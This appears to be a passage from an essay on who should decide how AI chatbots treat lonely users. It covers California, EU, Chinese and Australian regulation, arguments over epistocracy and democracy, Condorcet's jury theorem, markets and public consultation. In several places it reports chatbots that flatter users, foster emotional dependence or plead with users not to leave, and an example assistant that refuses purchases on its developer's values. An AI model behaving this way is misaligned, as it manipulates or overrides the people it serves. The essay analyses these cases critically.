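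The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, notes that companies must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, but that the law doesn't suggest any. No official results exist yet, but from July 2027 companies must report each year how often they referred users to a crisis service. Those figures will be useful, but a rise could mean that more users are in distress or that the software has become better at detecting distress.

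The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed an earlier, broader draft that would have given every user the three-hour reminder and also targeted features meant to increase use. Legislators dropped the provision on those features, although it came closest to addressing the problem of companies rewarding their chatbots for keeping people talking.

They returned to the subject within a year. On 10 September 2026 the governor signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law. Lecher (2026) reported on it and other bills that day in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, which denies responsibility for his death.

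According to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, Adam's Law replaces SB 243's duties towards minors with much stricter ones. By default, a child can use a companion chatbot for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day. The company must also turn off notifications and, with some exceptions for older teenagers, the chatbot's memory of past conversations. Only a parent can change these settings.

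The law also covers what the chatbot says. Mondaq's *California Opens the Courthouse Door* lists behaviour that companies must take reasonable measures to prevent, including encouraging emotional dependence, simulating romantic interest in a child, flattering the child excessively and discouraging the child from asking an adult for help. California therefore requires something like OpenAI's rule about human relationships when the user is a child. Families can sue if a violation causes actual harm, but emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress". The law doesn't define this term, so judges and juries will have to make that value judgement case by case.

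The time limits go beyond the available evidence. OpenAI's trial linked heavier use of ChatGPT with worse outcomes, but it didn't test limits on use, and it wasn't about children. Legislators could reasonably argue for accepting weaker evidence, because a child loses very little by spending an hour less with a chatbot and could be seriously harmed if she isn't protected. Their argument would be more convincing if they also had a plan to find out whether the limits work. The independent audits that the law requires could help with this if they measure how children fare as well as whether companies comply.

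Adults may feel the effects too. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that a company must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. If it does the second, it can't relax the settings for a user until it actually knows that she is an adult. A lonely woman of 50 who doesn't want to prove her age might find that her chatbot stops after an hour. Mill would have objected to this limit, although the woman can avoid it by proving her age.

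### Manipulation and dependence in Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act bans certain kinds of manipulation, whatever the user's age. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and breaking it can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Suppose a chatbot pleads with the lonely user not to leave whenever she says goodnight. To apply the ban, a regulator would have to establish that:

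- the chatbot uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques
- their aim or effect is to distort her behaviour by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision
- she makes a decision that she wouldn't otherwise have made
- this causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of their age, disability or social or economic situation.

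These conditions mostly protect the user's ability to make up her own mind, which a desire theorist would welcome. They don't require a regulator to decide whether friends are better than chatbots. But the regulator still needs a view of what is bad for the user to judge "significant harm", and a slow drift away from her friends could be very hard to prove.

The European Commission proposed the original ban in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Its provision on manipulation covered only subliminal techniques, and legislators added manipulative and deceptive techniques during the negotiations. They had little evidence about modern chatbots, so they acted mainly on a principle about autonomy. It is hard to know what the ban has achieved, because a design that a company quietly abandons leaves no public record.

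China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, deal with dependence more directly. In a draft published in December 2025, the country's internet regulator proposed forbidding companies from designing services with the goal of replacing social interaction or causing addiction. It also proposed requiring a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use, and a person to take over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide. Companies would have had to assess users' emotions and their level of dependence.

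That last duty shows why it matters who weighs wellbeing against other aims. A company can assess someone's dependence only by watching her closely, and in China the state may be able to obtain what the company learns. The rules are too recent for anyone to know their effect on loneliness.

### Australia's age limit

Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media accounts is not an AI law, but it is a good example of how legislators act when experts disagree. In October 2024, while researchers still disagreed about how social media affects adolescents, more than 140 Australian and foreign experts signed an open letter against a ban, calling it too blunt. The government introduced its bill the next month. A Senate committee gave the public about a day to comment, and Parliament passed the bill about a week after it was introduced.

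The law took effect on 10 December 2025. Platforms that fail to take reasonable steps to keep younger children from having accounts face fines of up to A$49.5 million, and parents can't consent to an exception. Australia's online safety regulator reported that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-January 2026.

The companies clearly acted, but one child can have several accounts, and a child who loses one may open another with a false birth date or watch videos without logging in. The figure also doesn't show whether children sleep better or see their friends more. The regulator planned an evaluation of at least two years to answer such questions, so its longer-term findings aren't due before the end of 2027.

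The limit will be hard to evaluate because it began everywhere in Australia on the same day. If teenagers' mental health improves, something else may be the cause. If Parliament had introduced the limit in some states a year before others, researchers could have compared them. Legislators often have to act before there is enough evidence, but they can introduce a law in a way that helps researchers measure its effects.

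### When officials choose the values

Governments also set AI systems' goals for reasons that have little to do with research on wellbeing. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The neutrality principle bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers.

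Many people would agree with it as stated. But the order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology, and lists ideas about transgender identity and systemic racism among its examples. It doesn't treat any conservative idea this way. Someone whose friends have dropped her because she is transgender needs advice that takes some view of her situation, and a developer that wants federal contracts now has a reason to worry about which view its model takes.

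The order applies only to what the government buys, and governments have to choose somehow. Trump had just won an election in which such issues were prominent, so his supporters could say that voters wanted this. The difficulty with letting elected officials decide is that they may choose values that a wellbeing researcher wouldn't connect with wellbeing, and the next president may choose the opposite ones.

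China goes much further. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes harmony, patriotism and friendship. The measures also forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. Some of the twelve values could appear on a philosopher's list of what makes a life go well, but the Communist Party decides what they mean. Citizens can't vote the Party out, so China's rules aren't evidence for or against the accountability of elected officials. The rules do show what a government can do with the power to set a chatbot's values when courts and voters can't restrain it.

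### Lobbying, delay and reversal

Elected officials also face commercial pressure, though less directly than product managers do. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* describes years of intense lobbying by technology companies in the state. The industry group TechNet opposed SB 300, a later bill that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed. OpenAI and the child-safety group Common Sense Media had been preparing rival ballot measures on children and AI, but in January 2026 they agreed on a joint one.

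Political scientists call it capture when an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that they serve it instead of the public. It is unclear whether this happened in California. Lobbying could explain the weakening of SB 243, but bills lose provisions for many reasons, including bad drafting. Adam's Law would also be hard to explain if the companies had captured the legislature. A company that helps write a rule may know which version is workable, but legislators with little technical staff can't easily tell that kind of advice from special pleading.

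Legislatures are usually slow. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, while the European ban took almost four years from proposal to application. California was quicker, replacing its rules for minors eleven months after the governor approved them. Even that is a long time for chatbots, whose behaviour can change several times a year. But a company's ability to act quickly helps users only when the company wants to fix the problem, as Facebook's slow response to its own researchers' warnings suggests.

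Elections can undo good work as well as bad. President Biden issued a broad executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Mulligan and Bamberger describe how the Biden administration recruited AI specialists and set up ways for agencies to share what they learned about risks. A new president can quickly disperse expertise that took an agency years to build. A statute lasts longer than an executive order because the legislature must vote to repeal it.

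### How officials' mistakes get corrected

Defenders of officials can accept most of these criticisms and reply that public institutions can correct their mistakes. An opponent of a law can challenge it in court, testify against it at a hearing or campaign against the people who passed it. Chatbot users have far weaker remedies against a company's internal rules.

Courts sometimes block laws about wellbeing. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis of SB 243 that courts had suspended two related California laws while litigation continued. Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law* reports that a technology trade group has asked a federal court to strike down compulsory mental health warnings on social media. The group argues that the state can't force companies to act as its "mouthpiece". Courts are better at protecting rights than at finding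 out whether a policy works, and a judge could rule on this argument without deciding whether the warnings help teenagers.

Hearings can reveal mistakes, and Adam's Law suggests that legislators sometimes return to unfinished work. But legislators tend to hear from people with the strongest feelings or the most money, and an adult who is content with her companion chatbot is unlikely to travel to Sacramento to testify.

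Elections work best when voters can see what a decision has done. *An Experimental Study of Electoral Incentives and Institutional Choice* (Woon, 2014) starts from the theory that politicians have a reason to pander when voters know less than they do and can't observe a policy's results. Politicians may then do what looks good instead of what they believe will work. Rules about wellbeing make pandering tempting. Parents can see that a chatbot now stops after an hour, but they can't see whether teenagers across the state are less lonely, so a legislator can take credit for the limit whether or not it helps. A published evaluation would make this harder, especially if it were due before the next election.

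### After the November 2026 elections

*Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally*, an opinion column in The Business Times written after the American midterm elections, reports that Democrats won sizeable majorities in both chambers of Congress. Its writer, a former senior UNESCO official, reads the result partly as a mandate to regulate AI. Some winning candidates had campaigned on the subject. But voters were also angry about prices, corruption and a war with Iran, so it is hard to say how many of them voted for AI regulation, let alone for a particular chatbot rule.

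The column describes several bills that members of the outgoing Congress had introduced. Bernie Sanders proposed a cabinet-level office to oversee AI development. Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim wanted a safety board with access to models before their release. Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed treating AI systems as products, which would make it easier to sue over harm they cause. These were still proposals, and the companies' safety commitments of September 2026 were voluntary.

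Bills that haven't passed expire when this Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January 2027. Trump has threatened to veto any AI bill he disagrees with, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Elon Musk reportedly spent almost half a billion dollars on Republican campaigns in 2026, but Republicans still lost. That is some evidence that money doesn't decide elections, though it may still influence what the winners are willing to propose.

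The states have been more active, with more than two dozen laws on child safety, social media and AI in 2026, by Mondaq's count. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy. He also wanted Congress to override state AI laws, but not those on child safety. Adults have less protection. Of the federal bills in the column, the one from Durbin and Hawley would probably help the lonely user most, because it could let her sue if a chatbot harmed her, though she would have to persuade a court that the chatbot caused the harm.

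## Whether knowing better gives a right to decide

Nobody has yet shown that AI developers, wellbeing researchers or legislators reliably know what is good for a lonely person. But suppose one company did know. In repeated trials, its chatbot's advice makes users happier, gives them more of what they want and improves their friendships, so the advice succeeds by all three theories of wellbeing. It still wouldn't follow that the company has the right to set the goals of everyone's chatbot, including those used by people who have seen the evidence and want something else.

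### From Plato's ship to epistocracy

In Book VI of the *Republic*, Plato compares a democratic city to a ship, with the people as its owner and politicians as its sailors. The owner is bigger and stronger than anyone else aboard, but he is slightly deaf and short-sighted and knows little about sailing. The sailors quarrel over who should steer, although none of them has learned how. They persuade or drug the owner to get control of the ship, and dismiss the one man who understands navigation as a useless stargazer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy*, Plato's complaint is that politicians have to appeal to people who can't think well about difficult issues, so experts in manipulation win office. He wanted philosophers to rule instead.

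Plato's ship comparison leaves out the choice of destination. A navigator knows how to reach Corinth, but the owner or the passengers usually decide whether to go there. Plato thought philosophers also knew the best destination, but that is a claim to moral expertise, which is very hard to check. The comparison also doesn't clearly favour companies over politicians, since a company that wins users with a flattering chatbot resembles the sailors more than the navigator.

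Philosophers call rule by those who know more epistocracy. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), a critique of the philosopher David Estlund, sets out the argument for it in premises. For chatbots, the argument would be:

1. Some answers to the question of how a chatbot should treat lonely people are better than others.
2. A small group knows the better answers, and most people don't.
3. If there are better answers, the people who know them should decide.
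4. So the small group should decide.

Estlund grants versions of the first two premises and rejects the third, that knowing better gives a right to decide. Some democrats instead reject the first premise and treat political questions as matters of taste. Others reject the second and hold that everyone knows about equally much. Neither reply is very convincing here, because a chatbot that told the lonely user nobody will ever like her would surely do worse than one that suggested a phone call, and someone who has run trials on loneliness knows things that most of us don't.

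### Experts and bosses

In *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of a debate in the online magazine *Cato Unbound*, Estlund argues that knowing better doesn't give someone a right to decide. He imagines asking someone who claims power because they know more, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If knowing what was right gave people authority, Catholics would be entitled to rule everyone else if they were right about what the laws should be. We would have to settle whether they were right before we knew who was in charge. Worse, if Catholics were powerful enough, they would be the only ones who had to settle it.

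He thinks expertise can justify authority only if the claim to expertise is acceptable from every reasonable point of view. A reasonable view can be mistaken, but it can't be crazy or vicious, so the objection that an arrangement gives too much power to the fairies doesn't count. Presumably, though, someone could reasonably doubt that OpenAI's staff know what is good for her.

Estlund, in *Why Not Epistocracy?*, applies this test to a moderate proposal from John Stuart Mill, who wanted to give every adult a vote and educated people more than one. Estlund accepts that education makes people better at governing, other things being equal. But educated people may share some other trait that makes them worse at it. If they are disproportionately rich or white, a government could correct for this by giving the extra votes to a representative sample of them. A reasonable person could still suspect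 a bias that nobody can measure, or one nobody has thought of yet. Estlund considers such a suspicion enough to defeat Mill's proposal, even if it is false, because privileged groups have so often had biases of this kind.

This objection applies easily to AI developers, who are more optimistic about AI than the public is and whose employers profit when people use it. A user could reasonably suspect that people who choose to build chatbots tend to undervalue time with friends. She could also suspect that psychologists overrate therapy, so the objection isn't a reason to give the developers' authority to researchers instead.

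Estlund also considers Aristotle's point that even the wisest person usually decides better after deliberating with others. Such deliberation need not be democratic, because a ruling elite could listen to everyone and then vote in private, so that people improve the decision without having any power over it. OpenAI treats its expert council and the public's feedback in much this way.

Estlund was answering the economist Bryan Caplan, who replied in *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that majorities boss people too. Caplan argued that a panel of economists that stops a majority from imposing a tariff mainly prevents the majority from bossing consumers. He added that if it is arrogant to boss people because you know better, it must be more arrogant to boss them when you don't know better. In *On Bosses*, published there the same year, Estlund agreed that majorities boss people. He thought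 his question sometimes has a satisfactory answer, but that "because I know best" isn't one. In a further reply there, Caplan found "because there are more of us" even less satisfactory, and suspected that the test of general acceptability comes close to assuming that democracy is right.

The philosopher Thomas Mulligan argues more broadly that objections like Estlund's would defeat not only epistocracy but also democracy and every other plausible arrangement. This seems a serious problem for Estlund's test, which depends heavily on which objections count as reasonable. But Estlund's simpler point still holds, that knowing better does not by itself give anyone a right to decide. An AI company that claims this right has to offer some reason besides its knowledge, such as its users' consent. Elected officials have to offer one too, and can at least point to an election.

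### The right to a competent decision

Jason Brennan, who defends epistocracy, agrees with Estlund that knowledge doesn't entitle anyone to rule. He gives the example of a dietitian in his family, who knows better than he does what he should eat but has no right to force him to eat it. Brennan's *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011) argues instead that ignorance can disqualify people from holding power.

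Brennan imagines three juries. One convicts a defendant without listening to the evidence, another because of a bizarre conspiracy theory, and the third because the defendant is a Muslim. It would be unjust to enforce any of these verdicts, even if the defendant happened to be guilty. Brennan generalises this into the competence principle, which holds that it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or significantly alter their prospects, as a result of a decision made incompetently or in a morally unreasonable way. Voters choose the rulers who then impose decisions on everybody, so he concludes that people should have to show some political competence before they can vote.

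The principle can justify taking power from some people, but not giving it to anyone in particular, so an AI company can't use it to claim authority. It concerns decisions imposed by force. That makes it harder to apply to OpenAI, whose managers released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite their testers' doubts, because nobody forced users to use ChatGPT. It applies more clearly to legislators who limit how long a child may talk to a chatbot. On Brennan's view, they owe families a decision based on an honest look at the evidence, even if the limit they choose turns out to be wrong.

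Brennan's proposals are milder than Plato's. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Return of the Philosopher King?*, an extract from a draft of his book *Against Democracy*, lists several. One would weight each vote by the voter's score on a quiz. Another would draw thousands of people by lottery and let them earn a vote by taking part in exercises such as discussions with other citizens. A third would give a body of knowledgeable people the power to veto laws but not to make them. With that kind of veto, OpenAI's council could have blocked erotic chat in January 2026 instead of merely objecting to it. Brennan admits that nobody has tried the most promising forms of epistocracy, and that there isn't enough evidence to be sure any of them would do better than democracy.

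Juries may also be a poor model for elections. A court can question a few dozen potential jurors and dismiss the biased ones fairly cheaply. Testing millions of voters would cost far more, and would give a lot of power to whoever wrote the test. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* adds that restricting the vote can't guarantee a competent decision, because the people who pass may still choose badly.

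Brennan concedes that reasonable people would disagree about what a test of voter competence should include. He imagines a candidate who would help the economy but undermine civil liberties. A voter who cares mainly about civil liberties could decide competently without knowing any economics, but a test might exclude her. Brennan accepts that his system would probably be unjust for this reason, but thinks it would be less unjust than letting everyone vote. A test of competence about wellbeing would be even harder to write, because a hedonist and an objective-list theorist would disagree about some of the correct answers.

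### Judging democracy by its results

Brennan thinks the choice between democracy and epistocracy ultimately depends on which works better. Many democrats are willing to argue on the same terms. Philosophers call such arguments instrumental because they justify a procedure by its results.

A common instrumental argument for democracy is that rulers look after people who can vote them out. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on democracy notes that Black Americans secured many more benefits from the state after they regained the vote in 1965. It also cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press.

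John Dewey argued that experts need the public to tell them where the problems are. A psychologist who recommends that chatbots say "call a friend" may not realise how this sounds to someone with no friends until that person tells her. Like Aristotle's point, this supports consulting people but doesn't support giving them power. Mill argued that taking part in politics makes people more active and thoughtful. Someone who has to help decide what chatbots should say to lonely people might think harder about what she herself wants from a chatbot.

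Critics reply that citizens of large democracies often know little about politics and tend to reason towards conclusions that suit their political identity. Politicians' errors about public opinion add to the problem. Steingrüber and Baum consider the claim that users would be better off if they had a say in an AI system's values. They find it plausible that biased experts would neglect some groups, and that members of those groups would not vote to neglect themselves. But defenders of democracy would have to show that this happens, and explain why people sometimes seem to vote against their own interests.

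### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published a more surprising instrumental argument in 1785. Suppose 101 people vote on whether a change to a chatbot will make its users less lonely. Each person has a 60% chance of being right, and the votes are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. The majority is right if at least 51 people are. To find the chance of this, we add together the chances that exactly 51 people are right, exactly 52, and so on up to 101:

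P(majority right) = Σ C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, for k = 51 to 101

Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k people are right. The total is about 98%. On average, about 61 people are right, and the number is usually within 10 of that, so it rarely falls below 51.

| Number of voters | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
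| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Adding voters makes the majority more reliable if each is right more than half the time, and less reliable if each is wrong more than half the time. Even a slight advantage is enough in a big electorate. With 10,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 97.7% of the time. (The encyclopedia's entry on democracy gives 99.97%, which seems to be a slip.)

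Real voters are rarely independent, and voters who copy each other add little evidence, as do experts who copy each other. Secret ballots and a ban on discussion wouldn't solve the problem, because people who never speak to each other may still have read the same misleading article. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls such influences common causes and says voters share many of them.

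Suppose a misleading study reaches every voter on one question in five. Each voter is right 40% of the time on those questions and 65% of the time on the rest, which averages to 60% (0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 65%). A majority of 101 voters will nearly always be right when the evidence is good and nearly always wrong when it is misleading, so it is right only about 80% of the time. Adding a million more voters doesn't help, because they will all have seen the same study.

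The theorem also applies to experts. Eleven independent experts who are each right 80% of the time would produce a correct majority almost 99% of the time, slightly more often than the 101 voters. So the theorem can't show by itself that the public should decide, as Steingrüber and Baum point out. Which group is more likely to be right depends on how competent its members are and how many errors they share.

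The jury theorem also requires a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, a chapter separate from their encyclopedia entry, call this the theorem's main metaphysical assumption. The question of whether users will be less lonely in six months has a correct answer, once loneliness is defined. It is much less certain that there is a correct answer to how much loneliness is worth accepting for a given amount of enjoyment. If there isn't, the vote shows what most people prefer, and nobody can say that the majority was right 98% of the time. Steingrüber and Baum see a tension here, since many people favour democratic methods precisely because they doubt that such questions have knowable answers.

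Even if such a theorem applied, it would imply that anyone who lost a vote should conclude she had been mistaken, because a large majority would almost certainly be right. But most of us think that people who lose an election can reasonably go on believing they were right and try to win the next one.

### Equal standing

Some defenders of democracy think it is valuable whatever its results. Thomas Christiano argues this from public equality, which the encyclopedia's entry on democracy explains. He holds that everyone's interests matter equally, but that people have biased and unreliable views of their own interests and other people's. They also have an interest in being able to see that others treat them as equals. When people have to live under one arrangement and can't agree on what it should be, Christiano thinks the only way to treat them all visibly as equals is to give each an equal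 say.

An AI company whose advice really is best might also give every user's interests the same weight. But a user who disagrees with the company about what is good for her can't confirm this without relying on its judgement. In an election, anyone can see that she has one vote, like everybody else.

Elizabeth Anderson argues in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) that equality is mainly about how people relate to each other. In a society of equals, nobody has to grovel to a superior, and people accept a duty to justify their conduct to one another. On this view, a company, like an aristocrat, could wrong people by deciding for them without answering to them, even if it were kind and well informed.

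Equality alone may not justify choosing voting over other procedures. Brennan cites Estlund's objection that a coin toss is just as fair, since it gives nobody special treatment. A defender of equal standing can answer that a coin toss ignores what people think and so gives them no say. But this doesn't show that majorities decide well, and Estlund thinks a democratic procedure needs to do better than chance.

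A permanent minority poses a harder problem. If most voters find companion chatbots pathetic, people who rely on these chatbots could lose every vote about them. Christiano's principle sets some limits on the majority, because taking away the minority's basic civil rights would mean no longer treating them as equals. It isn't obvious whether such a right protects access to a companion chatbot.

Equal standing also supports elected officials less than it supports direct democracy. Estlund argues that under direct majority rule nobody is formally and permanently subject to particular other people. Landa and Pevnick (2019) reply that even if this is a good defence of direct democracy, it doesn't apply to representative government. A senator has powers that ordinary citizens lack. Citizens can elect and remove her, but this gives them a weaker kind of equality than an equal vote on every law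 would.

The argument also concerns decisions that people have to make together, such as which side of the road to drive on. A country doesn't need a single rule about how chatty an assistant should be. Christiano's reasoning is therefore strongest for laws and for settings that users can't change or avoid. A user who can choose how her chatbot behaves has more control over it than any vote would give her.

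### Whether a chatbot's values are an imposition

Steingrüber and Baum ask whether a developer who chooses a system's values has any power over its users that needs justifying. They distinguish authority from coercion. Someone with authority, such as a teacher, can give people real reasons to act by telling them what to do, while someone with coercive power, such as a police officer, can restrict people's freedom to act as they want.

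Most AI systems don't give their users orders, so Steingrüber and Baum concentrate on coercion. In their example, an AI assistant refuses to buy meat because of the values its developer chose. If the user can easily buy it herself or switch to another assistant, the developer isn't coercing her, any more than a vegan supermarket coerces its customers. But if that assistant is the only practical way to shop, the developer may be coercing her indirectly, much as an abusive partner might by controlling her bank account.

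They conclude that anyone who wants the public to choose an AI system's values in order to prevent illegitimate coercion has to establish four things:

- developers can coerce users through the values they choose
- such coercion would be unjustified
- a democratic procedure would justify it
- leaving the choice to experts could not avoid or justify it.

None of these is easy to show. A democratic procedure needs rules about who takes part and how they decide, and people can reasonably disagree about those too. If they need a fair vote to settle the rules, they first need rules for that vote. People with very different values may also agree only on principles too vague to guide a chatbot. Nearly everyone might support "Be kind to lonely people", but that principle doesn't determine whether the chatbot should mention a lonely user's friends.

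Experts might also have their own justification. Steingrüber and Baum mention maximising expected choiceworthiness, a rule for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. You rate each option according to each theory, multiply each rating by how likely you think that theory is to be true, and choose the option with the highest total.

Suppose a developer thinks that a desire theory of wellbeing is 60% likely to be true and an objective-list theory 40%. The desire theory rates a chatbot keeping a lonely user company at 10 and urging her to call a friend at 8. The objective-list theory rates them at 2 and 9. Weighted by these probabilities, keeping her company scores (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 2), or 6.8, and urging her to call scores (0.6 × 8) + (0.4 × 9), or 8.4. If the developer follows the higher score, the chatbot should urge her to call, even though the likelier theory favours keeping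 her company. This rule takes account of both theories, but somebody still has to choose the probabilities and put the theories' ratings on the same scale. A user who would have chosen different numbers could ask what gives the developer the right to choose them.

A chatbot is most likely to affect the lonely user by influencing what she wants, which involves neither coercion nor authority. For example, it might warmly agree that her friends have let her down, without ordering her to drop them or stopping her from calling. We normally accept this kind of influence from friends and novelists, so it isn't always wrong. But it may need justifying when a company profits from it and the user can't see that it is happening. Being free to switch to another chatbot doesn't protect her much if she doesn't realize she might want to.

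### Competing claims

If we can't prove which values are correct, we could look for a fair way of choosing them. In his 2020 paper, Gabriel says the central task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to identify the true principles. Gabriel and Geoffrey Keeling develop this idea in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025).

Two popular goals for AI systems are to do what people intend and to be helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and Keeling argue that both give too little guidance when a system serves several parties at once. A lonely chatbot user may want sympathy, while the business running the service wants her to keep using it and her sister wants a fair hearing. An instruction to be helpful doesn't specify whom the chatbot should help, or how much.

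Gabriel and Keeling also think that people usually defend these goals in the wrong way. In their view, an AI system's principles have to be justifiable to everyone it affects, including the sister, who may never have used the chatbot. They rely on fair processes for weighing everyone's claims to provide that justification. A developer that used such a process could explain how it took each person's claim into account, which is a better defence than "we know best".

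One approach to fairness, which Gabriel discusses in the 2020 paper, is to ask which principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Someone who might turn out to be the lonely user, her sister or a shareholder would probably reject a chatbot designed mainly to prolong conversations. It is less clear whether that person would protect the choice of a contented user with no friends, or insure against ending up isolated. This thought experiment can rule out some bad principles, but two honest people can still reach different answers.

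### The market's answer

A defender of AI companies may think the question of authority is irrelevant, because the companies sell a product that nobody has to buy. We don't ask who elected a novelist to decide how her characters treat each other, or who elected a therapist to hold views about friendship. People who dislike their views can stop reading the novel or find another therapist. On this view, a user's consent gives the company all the authority it needs, and she can withdraw that consent at any time.

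Markets can also satisfy people who disagree. Suppose 60 users want a chatbot that keeps them company and 40 want one that sends them back to their friends. A vote would give all 100 the first kind, but two companies could give everyone what they want. If a third group wants something else, a new company has a reason to provide it, even if the group would never win a vote.

In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley fears that people who want to make AI systems democratic would let majorities override minorities. He imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim and votes on every new building. The Muslims would probably never get a mosque. He also thinks it would be wrong to ban a product just because half of people hate it, a quarter like it and the rest don't care.

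Masley adds that many people who want a vote on chatbots' values would dislike the result. He cites polling in which more Americans viewed Jefferson Davis, the president of the slave-holding Confederacy, favourably than unfavourably, although some may have confused him with Thomas Jefferson. A chatbot that matched average American opinion would also be unsure about evolution. This is a fair warning against copying opinion polls, but few philosophers who defend democracy want that. They usually want people to deliberate and to respect minorities' rights.

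People may also choose more carefully in a market than in an election. One vote almost never changes the result, so a voter has little reason to study loneliness before voting on chatbot policy. A user who picks her own chatbot has more reason to be careful, because she gets the one she picks. She can also leave it at any time instead of waiting for the next election. Competition also lets researchers compare different companies' chatbots.

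This argument works well for products whose quality customers can judge. If a restaurant's food is bad, diners notice and go elsewhere. But people rated flattering chatbots highly and wanted to use them again, so competition could easily reward a company for giving bad advice pleasantly. Competition rewards products that people keep using, and continued use is a proxy for whether a product is good for them.

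### When leaving doesn't work

The comparison with a therapist also leaves out scale. A therapist with odd ideas about friendship might influence a few hundred people over her career, while an AI company can give the same ideas to hundreds of millions in one update. Bestselling authors also reach millions, but everyone gets the same book, so critics can read it and object. A chatbot's advice is private and different for each user, which makes a widespread fault harder for outsiders to notice.

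Users also have few leading companies to choose from. Whether these companies offer real alternatives matters more than how many there are, and they may have similar values. OpenAI and Anthropic both want their chatbots to support people's relationships with others. That may well be wise, but a user who wants a chatbot without this aim gains nothing by switching between them. Steingrüber and Baum therefore worry about both monopolies and AI systems that are too uniformly aligned.

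Some of the people a chatbot affects aren't its customers, so they have no subscription to cancel. If it persuades the lonely user that her sister was in the wrong, the sister may lose a relationship because of a product she has never used. Mill's defence of individual choice doesn't cover such cases. Gabriel argues in another essay that AI systems in some contexts must meet a standard of public justification and pay particular attention to their effects on the worst-off. This seems clearly right for a system that helps a government decide who gets benefits. It is more debatable for a companion app, though an app that changed how millions of people treat their families would be hard to regard as purely private.

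Switching chatbots can mean losing something valuable even when it costs no money. Suppose a rival chatbot would give the lonely user 2 more points of wellbeing a month than her current one, but she would lose 12 points' worth of shared history and familiarity by switching. She would need six months to break even, so she might reasonably stay with the worse chatbot. The company that runs it can let it get somewhat worse without losing her, and the more attached she is, the worse it can get. Competition therefore gives the least protection to customers who treat a chatbot as their closest friend.

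Anderson makes a similar point about employers in *Private Government* (2017). She thinks a boss can have arbitrary power over workers who are free to quit, just as Mussolini was a dictator even though Italians were free to emigrate. Most people depend on a job far more than on a chatbot, so her argument applies less strongly to AI users. It applies most to those who can't do their work without a particular assistant, or can't face an evening without it.

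Defenders of the market can accept these points and reply that state control makes all of these problems worse. A national law applies to everyone, comes from a single supplier and affects people who voted against it. People can escape it only by leaving the country. A user who dislikes Claude's advice can try ChatGPT, but if a law determined what every chatbot said to lonely adults, she would have no alternative. Defenders can also point to China, where the state's power over chatbots' values goes far beyond protecting users.

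This is a strong objection to a law that imposes one view of wellbeing on every product for adults. It is a much weaker objection to laws that give users more choice, for example by letting them take their conversation history to a rival or by making companies disclose what they train their chatbots to encourage. Masley himself worries about the concentration of power in AI companies and thinks voters may demand action against it. Developers who want to keep choosing their products' values have good reason to support laws that give users more choice, because their best claim to that right is that users can easily leave.

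## Consulting the public about an AI system's goals

Even if users could easily switch chatbots, each company would still have to decide how its chatbot behaves by default, and many lonely users will never change those settings. A company that wants a better basis for its defaults than its staff's opinions can ask the public, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have tried this.

To consult the public properly, a company has to choose a question, recruit participants, inform them, gather and combine their judgements, turn the result into a behaviour specification, train or instruct the model to follow it, and publish what it rejected and why. The organisers' choices at each step can change the outcome. Anthropic's 2023 consultation, run with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, is a good example because the organisers recorded most of their choices.

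### Asking a thousand Americans

Anthropic invited people to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" An open invitation like this lets participants raise matters the company hasn't thought of, but it also attracts rules that hardly anyone would oppose, such as that the chatbot should be kind. A narrower question, such as which of two replies to a lonely user is better, would have forced people to choose between things they value, but the company would have decided which choices they faced.

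*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The team couldn't match the population by race because it depended on a survey company's demographic data. It also excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter probably improved the answers, but it left out people who may later use a chatbot without having followed the news about AI.

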